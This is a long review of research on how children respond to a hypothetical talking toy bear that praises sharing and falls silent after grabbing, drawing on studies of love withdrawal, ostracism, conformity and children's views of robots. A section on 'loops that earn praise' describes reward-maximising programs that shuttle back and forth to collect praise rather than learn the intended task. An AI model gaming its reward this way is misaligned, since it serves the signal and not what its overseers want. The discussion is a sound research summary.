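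Love withdrawal can still change behaviour. In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (2004), Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci asked college students whether their parents' affection had depended on how they behaved in four areas (helping others, controlling their emotions, schoolwork and sport). They found that students who remembered more conditional affection were more likely to do what their parents had wanted. But these students felt an inner compulsion to do it, their satisfaction after a success soon faded, and they felt ashamed when they failed. They also resented their parents more. In a companion study, mothers who remembered conditional affection from their own parents reported lower well-being, and their daughters tended to describe being treated in a similar way by their mothers.

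The first study could almost be a description of Nina, who shares to avoid feeling like a bad girl.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Haines and Schutte found a similar pattern across later research. Conditional regard was associated with introjected motives, self-esteem that depended on success, and symptoms of depression. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, since researchers can't randomly assign parents to make their affection conditional for years. Most of it comes from teenagers and young adults who answered questionnaires about both their parents and themselves. A depressed student may remember her mother as colder than she was, and a child who is anxious by temperament may notice small changes in a parent's warmth that a sibling would miss.

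A child who loses a bear's warmth for two minutes usually has other people to go to, so I expect any effect to be much smaller than that of a cold mother. However, the research also gives reason for caution about the bear's praise. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* classes praise for complying as conditional affection and regular time set aside for play as unconditional. Praise for sharing is a small extra if the bear is friendly at breakfast whatever happened the day before. But if it offers games only after the child shares, most of the affection she gets from it is conditional.

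### What exclusion does to five-year-olds

Researchers often study ostracism with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Watson-Jones, Whitehouse and Legare (2016), in *In-Group Ostracism Increases High-Fidelity Imitation in Early Childhood*, used it with 176 children aged five and six. Each child put on a yellow visor and wristbands and was told she was in the yellow group. She then played with three computer-controlled players, presented as children, who were either all yellow or all green. In the exclusion version, she got the ball three times and then watched the others throw it to one another for two minutes, the same length of time as the bear's silence.

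Afterwards the child watched a video in which a woman wearing the same colour as the other players performed a pointless routine. The woman swept a finger across her eyebrow, pressed a cube to her forehead and tapped it twice on a peg. The researchers then gave the child the same objects and scored her imitation out of six.

Children who had been excluded copied more than those who had been included, with average scores of 3.38 and 2.84. The gap was larger when the child's own group did the excluding or including (3.55 and 2.77) than when the green group did (3.20 and 2.91), and the green group's gap could be due to chance. But the direct test of whether the effect depended on the group was not significant, so it is safer to conclude that exclusion by either group increased copying than that only exclusion by one's own group did. Children showed signs of anxiety in 21% of the observed intervals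 when their own group excluded them and 12% when the green group did. The more anxious children did not reliably copy more.

Two minutes of exclusion made the children keener to copy what other people did, even though the routine they copied helped nobody and had no moral content. Watson-Jones and colleagues predict that children would also copy bad behaviour if it looked like a way back into the group, but did not test this. A bear that goes silent might similarly make a child more eager to please it, whether it is encouraging sharing or something else. The finding is therefore a reason to expect exclusion to make children comply, but not to expect it to teach them a value.

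Children also react when they see someone else left out. In *Children Draw More Affiliative Pictures Following Priming With Third-Party Ostracism*, Song, Over and Carpenter (2015) showed four- and five-year-olds videos of ostracism. These children then drew pictures with more signs of closeness between people than children who had watched other videos.

### When robots do the excluding

Robots that look nothing like people can still make people feel left out. In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) had 36 young adults play a physical ball game with two machines, one like a desk lamp and the other a ball that rolled on a dome. Twelve of them each received only 4 of the 39 throws. They described feeling rejected and ignored, and reported less control, belonging and sense of meaningful existence than the twelve who got a fair share. Their self-esteem was not reliably lower.

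In *The Effects of Observing Robotic Ostracism on Children's Prosociality and Basic Needs*, Correia, Neto and colleagues (2024) adapted the game for 52 children aged five to ten, who watched two robots play with another child. The researchers had filmed these games beforehand, according to Instituto Superior Técnico. In one version the robots shared the ball equally, and in the other they threw it to each other and left the child out.

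Even the five-year-olds could tell when the robots were excluding the child. Those who watched exclusion reported less belonging and control than those who watched inclusion, and they then behaved more prosocially towards another child. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem or sense of meaningful existence.

Filipa Correia, who led the study, suggests in the Interactive Technologies Institute's *Robotic ostracism and children* (2024) that educators could use robots that exclude to demonstrate social norms. The children's extra kindness is a reason to try this, though they may have been kind in order to feel accepted again. They were also bystanders, so the experiment doesn't show how the excluded child in the film would have treated a friend afterwards. When the bear goes silent, its owner is in that child's position.

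Despite this, the children were very willing to play with the same robots after the experiment, possibly because the robots were new to them. So a company can't conclude that its toy's silences don't bother a child just because she keeps playing with it.

Correia also imagines a case of exclusion that nobody designed, in which Siri never understands a child's accent but always understands her friends. A bear with the same fault would respond to Sam but not to its owner, whether or not the owner had grabbed anything.

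### A pause in the game or a friend's rejection

How a child takes the bear's silence depends partly on whether she treats the bear as a playmate. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* (Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues, 2025), 147 children aged 5 to 12 played an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. One player proposes how to divide something, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The players took turns and played repeatedly, so a child could repay a generous offer or punish a mean one.

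The children reciprocated with the robot much as they did with the other child. With both, those aged eight to ten reciprocated less than younger and older children. The game doesn't test friendship, because a child can punish a mean offer from an opponent she doesn't care about. The researchers asked separately about closeness, trust and social support, and these also varied with age. The results do suggest that a child may answer a machine's behaviour in kind, and so respond to a silent bear by refusing to speak to it.

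*When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023) found that children thought an unequal division was fairer when a robot got the smaller share than when a child did, and that they expected the robot to be less upset. Younger children distinguished less between robots and children than older ones did. So a five-year-old is probably more likely than a ten-year-old to treat the bear's silence as she would treat Sam's.

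The bear's rule is also more complicated than taking turns. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes indirect reciprocity, in which a person who helps somebody gains a better reputation and so gets help from others. The bear's rule works this way, since the bear is warm to the child after she is kind to Sam. When she grabs Sam's truck, she has taken nothing from the bear. She might see its silence as a referee stopping play, or as a friend taking Sam's side.

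She is more likely to see the bear's silence as a pause in a game if she knew the rule beforehand, if it also applies to Sam, and if play always resumes in the same way. The hiding tortoise met these conditions reasonably well, because the experimenters explained the hiding in advance and it interrupted the game for everybody. She is more likely to see the silence as rejection if the bear has often called her its best friend and then stops talking to her while still talking to other children.

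This causes a practical problem when two children are in the room. If the bear goes silent for both, Sam loses his truck and then the bear's attention. If it keeps chatting with Sam, the child who grabbed the truck is in much the same position as a child left out in Cyberball. An adult can comfort Sam and speak to the other child a minute later, but the bear's rule doesn't allow for this.

### Three versions of the silence

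In the version closest to time-out, the bear explains the rule on its first day with the child and again when the rule applies: "Sam was still using the truck. I stop playing for two minutes when somebody grabs, and then we can play again." A row of lights goes out one by one to show the time passing, because few five-year-olds know how long two minutes is. When the bear starts playing again, it asks whether Sam has the truck back.

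The explanation may itself improve behaviour somewhat. *Multiple needs and multiple treatments* describes a recent trial in which setting clear rules beforehand reduced disruptive behaviour, as did responding afterwards with praise or ignoring. An explanation also gives the child something to dispute when the bear is wrong. This version could still teach a child, like Ada, to share only when the bear can hear, but it is the least likely to make the child feel unloved.

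In another version the bear says in a small, hurt voice, "That made me sad. I don't want to play with you now." This combines love withdrawal with explicit rejection. Erel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the board game Connect 4, in which a robot told some participants that it didn't want to play with them again. Their self-esteem fell relative to that of participants who weren't told this.

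The hurt voice would probably work fastest on a child who adores the bear, because she has the most to lose. But it directs her concern to the bear instead of Sam, so she may kiss the bear, apologise to it and keep the truck. Changing "me" to "Sam" in the bear's first sentence would turn it into induction, and dropping the second sentence would remove the rejection. The bear also has no feelings to hurt, which raises a separate objection about deception. Some toys already use similar protests when a child tries to leave.

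In the company's original design, the bear goes silent without explanation, so the child might conclude that it is cross, asleep or out of battery. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on groups of people and robots, notes that people tend to detect ostracism even where there is none. A child who feels excluded may try to win the bear back, but she has to guess how, and she could as easily sing to it or shout at it as return the truck. Lost internet connections would make guessing harder, because they cause the same silence whatever the child has done.

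These predictions rest on research with parents, ball games and other robots, so the company should test them with its own bear. During a silence, an adult could ask the child why the bear has stopped talking and when it will start again. If she says, "Because I took the truck, and it comes back when the lights go out," she has understood the silence as a time-out. If she says, "It doesn't like me any more," the company should change the bear, even if she has stopped grabbing.

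## What a child thinks the machine's reward means

A child who says the bear went quiet "because I took the truck" knows what triggers the silence, but she may not know what it is for. Similarly, when the bear tells her she was kind to give Sam a turn, she can treat the praise as a pleasant reward or as a message about what somebody wants her to do.

### A payoff or a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a human version of the bear's task. A father wants his daughter to share her toys, so he rewards her for sharing and punishes her for hoarding. She may treat his praise as a reward in itself and share to get more of it, or she may treat it as a message and wonder why he is pleased. If she wonders why, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she would want anyway, such as lasting friendships, even though she hasn't seen this happen yet. Or she may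 adopt his preference and come to like sharing for its own sake, which is internalisation.

When the father stops commenting, the daughter who shared to get his praise gradually gives it up, but the daughter who took his praise as a message about sharing carries on, because she has heard nothing against it. If she expected sharing to bring friendships and none come, she will eventually lose faith in it too, though not because the praise stopped.

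The bear goes silent to mark a grab as wrong, so a child who reads its reactions as messages can't assume its silence means nothing. If the battery dies just after she hands Sam the truck, she may conclude that sharing was wrong.

A child can also learn more from praise or scolding by treating it as a message than by treating it as a payoff. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair within reach of the kitchen counter and a knife. If the scolding is only a payoff, it makes the chair unattractive, but if he takes it as a message, he can work out that the counter and the knife are probably forbidden too. A child who takes the bear's praise as a message might similarly work out that she should let Sam finish his turn, although the bear has never praised her for it. The bear's designers need children to generalise in this way, but that depends on the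 child believing that somebody has a purpose in mind.

The evidence that children read rewards this way is mostly indirect. They copy a demonstration more closely when the adult makes eye contact or says their name, both signs that she means to teach them something. A talking toy can also say a child's name, but these experiments used human teachers. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Up to three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. The rewarded children may have learned from the reward that the vegetable was worth eating, or they may just have got used to the taste.

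In older experiments on teaching, learners who thought the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. If a toy bear lavishly praises an eight-year-old for sharing one crayon, she might think it had expected less of her.

### Loops that earn praise

Adults seem to intend their rewards as messages, however children interpret them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 adults to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path into a house without trampling the flowerbeds. Each dog took one step, and the adult responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats.

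Most people rewarded a dog for each step in the right direction. This works well if the dog takes the reward to mean "you're going the right way". But a dog that wants as many treats as possible would do best to step forward, collect a treat, step back and repeat, without ever going into the house. Of the 39 adults, 36 gave feedback that allowed at least one such loop. A second experiment had almost the same result, whether the feedback scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

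Ho and colleagues describe the two kinds of learner mathematically. One chooses the action with the highest value, which is its immediate reward plus the later rewards it makes possible. This learner multiplies later rewards by a discount between 0 and 1, which is lower if the learner is impatient. The other starts with a degree of belief in each rule the teacher might have in mind. After each reward or punishment, it multiplies its belief in each rule by how likely that feedback would be if the rule were correct.

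In three further experiments, each with 180 adults, people trained both kinds of computer program over ten rounds. They could teach the whole route to programs that looked for the intended rule. The programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but often went back and forth along it to collect praise, and people didn't reduce the rewards that kept the programs doing this. The better a program was at maximising reward, the less likely it was to learn the task. One of the experiments presented the learner as Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. The adults could only praise or scold him, and the results were similar.

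The virtual Alex had no interests apart from praise, so this result doesn't show that real children exploit loops. Ho and colleagues leave that question open, and think children can probably read adults' feedback as messages. But the experiments suggest that toy designers, as adults themselves, will tend to write rules with loops in them.

The bear's rule has a loophole. The child grabs the truck from Sam, waits out the bear's silence, gives the truck back, hears the bear call her kind, and grabs it again. She can't give Sam the truck while he already has it, so each grab gives her another chance to "share" it.

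Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values two minutes with the truck at 6 units, two minutes without the bear at −12, and the bear's praise and game at 10. She loses 6 overall by grabbing the truck but gains 10 by giving it back, so each loop leaves her 4 ahead. If the bear doesn't detect the grab, she gains 16. If she is impatient and values a reward two minutes away at only a fraction *d* of its full value, a loop in which the bear detects the grab is worth −6 + 10*d*, which is positive only if *d* is above 0.6. Many five-year-olds are probably too impatient for this, and a child who ignores the loop at five might find it appealing at seven.

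There are several ways to break the loop, all with drawbacks:

- **Make the silence longer.** It would have to cost her more than 16 units, and she may wander off before it does.
- **Ignore the return of a grabbed toy.** The loop would then lose her 6 units, but the bear would also stop encouraging her to make amends.
- **Take back on each grab exactly what the return earns.** Computer scientists use this method to make sure that no loop pays. It would work with stars, but the bear can't take back praise.
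- **Acknowledge the return without a game.** "Sam has his truck back" still tells her that she did the right thing, but gives her much less to collect.

A child who takes the bear's praise as a message has little reason to grab the truck again, because she understands that the point was for Sam to have it. But she can still guess the wrong rule. If the bear has praised her three times for handing Sam a truck, "share your things", "give Sam trucks" and "tell the bear about Sam" all fit the praise equally well, and more praise for handing him trucks won't help her choose between them.

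### What the bear's silence suggests about the bear

A child who looks for a message may also wonder about the sender. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, proposed that people who see a punishment simultaneously infer how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) developed this idea in a paper with the same main title, using three experiments with 1,254 people. Participants read about hypothetical societies and then learned that an authority had punished somebody. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, they rated how wrong the act was, how selfish the authority was, how much it cared about justice, and whether it was biased for or against the person punished. Their existing beliefs about the act and the authority affected how much the punishment changed their minds.

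The same reasoning applies to the bear, again with invented numbers. Suppose a child thinks the bear either is fair or wants something for itself. A fair bear would go silent after 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones. A self-interested bear would go silent 60% of the time, whatever the child did. The table shows how one silence should change the beliefs of three children who reason perfectly.

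| Child | Belief that the act was wrong, before and after | Belief that the bear is fair, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the bear, unsure about the act | 50% → 85% | 90% → 88% |
| Distrusts the bear, unsure about the act | 50% → 57% | 20% → 17% |
| Trusts the bear, fairly sure she did nothing wrong | 10% → 39% | 90% → 73% |

The first child learns a lot about grabbing, and the second learns very little. The third might be a girl taking back her own truck. She becomes less sure that she was in the right and loses some trust in the bear, so its next silence will teach her less. A few mistakes like this could make a trusting child suspicious.

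The experiments were about societies and their authorities, not toys, and no five-year-old does these calculations. But a child can still suspect that the bear has an ulterior motive. It invites her to play every time she shares, so she might decide that its praise is meant to keep her playing. If the company makes money from the time she spends with the bear, she would be partly right.

It may also matter whether she thinks the silence is about her or about the grab. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people expect punishments aimed at a person to send a different message from punishments aimed at an action. When the recipient misunderstood which kind it was, people predicted later behaviour from what the recipient believed. The study measured predictions, not actual behaviour, but it suggests that a company's good intentions don't ensure that a child will understand the silence as intended.

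### Moral rules, conventions and who may set them

Children treat only some messages about conduct as messages about right and wrong. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that, from about the age of three or four, children treat moral rules, such as not hitting, differently from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. They asked children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Children tended to say that wearing pyjamas would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts.

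Children see limits to what an authority can do. In a 1980 study by Donna Weston and Turiel, most children accepted that a school could let its pupils go without clothes, but not that it could let them hit each other. Marta Laupa, partly in work with Turiel, later asked schoolchildren whose instructions others should follow. Many chose a child whom the school had put in charge over an adult with no position there. They also took into account what the person knew, thought that a head teacher's authority largely ended outside the school, and rejected instructions to let a fight continue.

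Critics doubt that people everywhere draw the same line between morality and convention. In a 1993 study in Brazil and the United States, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that many people thought some disgusting but harmless acts were wrong in any country. So a child's family may influence which rules she thinks an authority can change.

Laupa's findings suggest that the bear could get authority from a parent, as a babysitter does. "Mum says Bear decides when we tidy up" gives the bear a position of authority and a subject it covers. The bear might also gain some authority by being right about dinosaurs, although this shouldn't make it an authority on fairness. A five-year-old should already be able to see without the bear that grabbing is wrong, because it makes Sam cry.

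The rules about sharing are less clear. If a girl keeps her birthday present to herself for an afternoon, she hasn't obviously wronged anybody, and parents disagree about whether she ought to lend it. Without a crying child to show her that she has done harm, she may rely more on the toy bear's response. The toy's response could therefore influence children most on questions where families differ.

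A parent can find out how a child sees a toy bear's rule against grabbing by asking, "If Bear said grabbing was OK, would it be OK?" A child who says yes thinks the rule depends on what the bear says. A child who says "No, because Sam would be sad" has a moral rule that doesn't depend on the bear, though the bear may have helped to teach it.

### What children think a robot feels

Whether a child can take a message from the bear's reactions depends partly on what the child thinks is behind them. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. For 15 minutes it chatted to each child, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave it. Then an experimenter interrupted the robot's turn in the game and told it to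 go into a closet. The robot objected that this wasn't fair and said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." The experimenter put it in anyway, and a researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It could be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
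| Its complaint about losing its turn was right | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| Nobody can own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Overall, 54% of the children thought it was wrong to put the robot in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test based on Turiel's work. A child's reasoning counted as moral only if the child said that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or the robot's welfare. Only 31% met all three conditions for the robot, but the test is demanding, since just 74% met them for a person.

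Most of these children seem to have thought of the robot as something between a person and an object, a possible friend that people could also buy and sell. However, the robot had just told every child that it was frightened, and one that went quietly into the closet might have got less sympathy. A person was also controlling the robot, which made it far more capable than other robots of the time, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody was doing so.

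Younger children go further. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports three studies with 415 children, mostly in primary school, who were asked about a boy, a humanoid robot and a toy bear. In the first study, 116 children aged 4 to 13 rated how much each had abilities such as memory and self-control, and feelings such as fear and happiness, on a scale from 0 to 3. Another 156 adults answered the same questions.

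| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking and self-control, rated by children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Feelings, rated by children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Feelings, rated by adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the later studies, with children aged 5 to 10, older children were less inclined to believe that the robot had feelings, and they thought it more acceptable to push it over or call it names. They also gave it fewer of the tokens they could exchange for a prize. Children who thought a robot or toy had more of a mind tended to give it more tokens.

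Some of the younger children may have been playing along, since an experimenter was watching them decide and a few even gave tokens to a rock. The toy bear in these studies was also ordinary. A bear that talks, remembers and responds has a toy's body but some of the robot's abilities, so children would probably rate its mind between the toy's and the robot's, or higher.

If belief in a robot's feelings fades with age, the bear's reactions will mean something different to the child as she grows up, even if the software stays the same. At five, she may think the bear is pleased with her. At ten, she may think a company recorded a cheerful voice, and then the praise is either a small reward or a message from the company.

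Children act on what a robot appears to feel. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues had 22 children aged 6 to 11 make a necklace with a robot that reacted to each bead they picked. When the robot looked happy, the children kept the bead 117 times out of 132. When it looked sad, they swapped the bead 124 times out of 132. Whether the robot showed the emotion with its face, its body or both made no detectable difference.

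In a small pilot study, children were supposed to make a necklace together with a robot that a person operated. Nobody gave the children anything for pleasing the robot, so they were apparently reading its expression as a message. But the necklace was a joint project, and bead colour has no right answer. The study shows that children will take a robot's preferences into account in a matter of taste. It doesn't test whether they would do so if the robot looked happy about something unkind.

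### Whether a robot can tell right from wrong

Children also hold robots at least partly responsible for what they do. *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot* describes two studies in which a robot called Robbie knocked over a block tower that another child had supposedly built and wanted to keep. In the first study, some children saw Robbie move by itself, and others saw a person apparently operating it with a wired device. When Robbie seemed to act alone, children were more likely to think it had a mind. The more they thought it had acted on purpose, the more they held it accountable. Five-year-olds attributed more of a mind to it than seven-year-olds did.

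A young child may think a toy bear goes quiet on purpose if it seems to decide for itself when to do so. If she has watched her father use his phone to set the rule for when it goes quiet, she is more likely to think he intended it. This could be an advantage, because she can argue with him about the rule.

Holding someone accountable is different from accepting their authority. A child can blame her little brother for knocking over a tower without thinking he can tell her what is fair. The closest evidence on authority is that 88% of the children in Kahn's study agreed with the robot that losing its turn was unfair. But the robot was complaining about its own treatment, and the children had seen it lose its turn, so they weren't relying on its word.

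Children also go along with robots that they think are wrong. Kahn's robot complimented the children on their orange shoes when their shoes were not orange. More than half said nothing, and 37% of those who kept quiet later said that they had wanted to be polite or that correcting the robot would have been awkward. A child who nods when a toy bear tells her that good friends always share may also be going along out of politeness.

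None of these studies tested whether children think a robot can make an act right or wrong by saying so. Using Turiel's method, a researcher could have a robot, a teacher and another child each say that grabbing is allowed, and then that wearing a hat indoors is allowed. If Turiel is right, children should reject all three claims about grabbing. Their response to its permission to wear a hat would show whether they grant the robot any authority.

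### Reasons and questions

When the bear gives a reason, the child can tell which rule its designers had in mind, which she can't learn from repeated praise alone. "Sam was waiting, and now he has a turn" fits the rule "share your things" much better than the rule "give Sam trucks". She can also check the reason against what she sees, so she has less need to trust the bear's motives.

Another option is for the machine to ask questions and let the child find the reason. Ottevanger (2023), in *Exploring Children's Choices in an Educational Game on Neurodiversity*, tried this with a robot at Delft University of Technology. Children played a game that presented moral dilemmas involving neurodiversity, the natural variation in how people's minds work, including dyslexia, autism and ADHD. After they made a choice, the robot asked them either to explain it or to consider its implications and consequences.

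Asking children to explain was the better way to bring out the values behind their choices, though the effect depended on when the robot asked. Some of their answers didn't match the values they had rated as important on a questionnaire. This is a reason for caution about relying on either measure, since a child may say kindness matters most to her and then choose what is fun.

This is very little evidence, since it comes from one master's thesis, and Ottevanger writes that hardly anyone has studied or developed such conversations between robots and children. The method was meant for children aged 8 to 12, who can explain themselves much better than a five-year-old. Ottevanger was also interested in whether children gained insight into their values, which is different from whether they treated anyone better afterward.

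The children in Delft also began to anticipate the robot's questions. That might mean they had started to think about their reasons before it asked, or only that they had an answer ready. If a bear asked "Why did you give Sam the truck?", which of these habits a child learned would depend a good deal on how the bear responded. If "Because he was waiting" earned a game and "Because then you play with me" earned a flat "okay", the child would soon learn to give the first answer, even when the second was true.

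## Copying robots and carrying habits over to people

A child can also learn by copying what a machine does, even if it never rewards her or goes quiet. If the bear always offers her the first turn in a game, she may start offering Sam the first turn, even though the bear has never praised her for it.

Psychologists call learning by watching others observational learning. In a 1965 experiment, Albert Bandura showed nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. In one version, a second adult punished the attacker at the end, and children who saw this version copied fewer of the attacks. But when an experimenter offered stickers and juice for showing what the attacker had done, they reproduced about as many attacks as the other children. They had learned the attacks too, and seeing the punishment had only affected whether they used them.

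A child can also copy the bear's silence. The next time Sam grabs something from her, she may stop speaking to him for a while, and a company that counts only how often she grabs or shares would never find out.

### Agreeing with three robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robots can put pressure on children by adapting a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants have the easy task of saying which of three lines is as long as a target line. In Asch's version, actors posing as participants answered first and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participants went along with the wrong answer 32% of the time.

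Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots. The robots sat around a table with a child, answered aloud before the child did, and sometimes turned to look at the child afterwards. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 22 took this "eye test" with the robots and 21 took it alone.

When the robots answered wrongly, the children with them made more mistakes than the children who were alone. When the robots answered correctly, there was no reliable difference, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. In the wrong-answer rounds, 74% of the mistakes matched what the robots had said. If the two wrong lines were equally tempting, a child who ignored the robots and misjudged the lines would still match them about half the time. On that assumption, the robots caused roughly half of the mistakes.

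Adults reacted differently from children. Twenty adults tested with human actors made more mistakes than 20 tested alone, but another 20 tested with the robots did not. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that size may matter, since children might see robots about 60 centimetres tall as on their own level.

The experiment doesn't show whether the children believed the robots. Some may have thought robots have better eyesight, and others may not have wanted to be the only one to disagree. The experimenter also introduced the robots by name and treated them like participants, so a child could have thought the adult wanted agreement. Asch found that people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. Private written answers would help here too, because a child who agrees aloud but writes the right answer is only complying.

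The experiment also had no group of children who took the test with other children, because it is hard to get children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than her classmates do. Judging the length of a line also has nothing to do with morals. Still, two of Asch's findings about people are useful for thinking about a toy. Pressure to conform increases with the size of the group, up to about four, so a single bear should have less influence than three robots. The pressure also falls sharply when just one other person disagrees with the group, so a brother who says "That's not fair, Bear" may make it much easier for the child to disagree too.

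### Copying generosity and perseverance

Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021), in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, tested whether children imitate a robot's sharing. Sixty-one children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot in four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the child and the robot could give away stickers. Some children saw the robot act very generously, and they gave away more stickers than those who saw it act less generously.

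In the first round only, the robot's generosity affected whether children gave anything. But its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round, so the influence did not wear off within the session. Because every child played with a robot, the experiment doesn't show whether the generous robot increased children's giving or the less generous one reduced it. The second possibility should worry toy makers more, because a toy that always plays to win and keeps its prizes could make a child less generous even if nobody programmed it with a rule about generosity.

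Children who saw the generous robot also believed that more children give things away, a kind of belief psychologists call a descriptive norm. This may explain some of the giving, because a child who thinks most children share has a reason to share that doesn't depend on a reward or on concern for anyone's feelings. That reason could persist after the robot is switched off, but it could also disappear after one morning with classmates who don't share.

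*Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer* (Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues, 2017) tested whether children would copy a robot's perseverance. Forty children aged five to nine took turns at shape puzzles with Tega, a plush robot about the size of a teddy bear. For half of them, Tega chose harder puzzles and said things like "I will choose this one because it looks challenging!" For the others, it chose puzzles no harder than the child's and made neutral remarks.

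Before and after playing, the children chose one statement from each of ten pairs. In each pair, one statement expressed a growth mindset, or belief in effort. Among the 33 children who finished both tests, the average number of growth statements chosen rose from 7.6 to 8.1 for those who played with the persevering robot and fell from 6.9 to 6.6 for the others. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but amounted to less than one statement.

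The children also worked on a hard puzzle with no time limit, while software recorded the time between their moves. On average, children with the neutral robot slowed down, while those with the persevering robot kept a steady pace. These timings are better evidence than the questionnaire, because children could do well on the questionnaire just by remembering the right answers.

However, the persevering robot also praised the children with lines such as "You are not afraid of a challenge. I like it!" and encouraged them during the hard puzzle. Its example, its praise and its cheerful company may all have contributed. To separate the effects of example and praise, researchers would need one robot that perseveres but never comments on the child, and another that praises effort but chooses easy puzzles itself.

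### Watching how a robot treats somebody else

Children also watch robots to decide how to treat them. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, each player had three LEGO bricks and could keep or risk them. If both players risked their bricks, each gained two more. A player who took the risk alone lost all three. Children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to take the risk, and then played with the same robot.

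Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% risked their bricks, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it keep its own bricks and leave the other child with nothing. Copying the robot would produce this difference, but so would ordinary caution. A child who keeps her bricks is sure of three, while one who risks them gets five if the robot cooperates and none if it doesn't. Taking the risk gets her more bricks on average only if the robot is more than 60% likely to cooperate, and her best clue to that is what it did last time.

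The researchers also simulated robots that learn from how children treat them. When the simulated children behaved like the real ones, robots using two of three common learning methods settled on cooperation. In theory, then, children can train a robot as well as learn from it.

The researchers would have needed a third game, between two children, to find out whether the robot had changed how children treat people. If children who had watched a selfish robot then kept their bricks from a classmate, caution about that robot could not explain it.

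### Trusting what a machine says

A child is more likely to follow a machine if she thinks it is competent. Researchers at Concordia University showed preschoolers a video of a competent robot beside an incompetent woman. Three-year-olds had no preference about which to learn from, but five-year-olds were much more likely to prefer the robot (The Sector, *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*). Stower, Kappas and Sommer also found that children trusted a robot over a human (*When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, 2024).

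In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, younger children were more willing to accept information from an unreliable person than from an unreliable robot. Older children rejected information from both. The bear's owner is therefore at about the age when the bear's record, including the times it wrongly stayed silent, starts to affect whether the child believes it.

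People sometimes trust a machine too much even after it has performed badly. *Honest machines?*, a cross-disciplinary review of children's trust in technology, cites an experiment in which adults followed a robot during what looked like an emergency, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. It also cites evidence that adults tend to rate generative AI's competence poorly but follow its advice anyway. Parents who want to know whether their child trusts a toy should therefore watch what she does after it gives her advice, as well as asking her.

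These experiments mostly test trust about facts, such as what an object is called, rather than about fairness, such as whose turn it is.

### Machines that reward "please"

All of these experiments measured what children did in a robot's presence or shortly after meeting one. Carry-over, a form of generalisation, happens when a child behaves with people in a way they learned with a machine. A child who shares only when the bear's light is on has not generalised the habit of sharing.

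Politeness is a convenient test of carry-over because researchers can count polite words. Parents had also started to worry that children who bark orders at a voice assistant would do the same to people. BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that two researchers surveyed and observed 274 people and found little reason to think that digital assistants were making adults ruder to one another. That may not hold for young children, who are still learning to be polite.

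Amazon and Google responded to these worries with optional features, called Magic Word and Pretty Please respectively. Both are reinforcement policies in the strict sense, but accounts of how they worked differ. *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amazon first developed a mode that rejected requests without "please". After being advised that this would probably backfire, Amazon switched to praising users who said "please" or "thank you". *Happy Robot*, an article on the industry site Voicebot, still calls Amazon's approach the stick and Google's the carrot. Yet The Next Web's *Google Assistant puts an end to impolite queries with ‘Pretty Please’ feature* (2018) reported that Google's assistant would stay mute until the user asked politely. The likeliest explanation is that these accounts describe different versions.

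| Version | What it detects | What it gives or withholds | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's early mode | Whether a request includes "please" | Ignores the request if it doesn't | Until the child says it |
| Amazon's later mode | "Please" and "thank you" | Adds praise | One remark |
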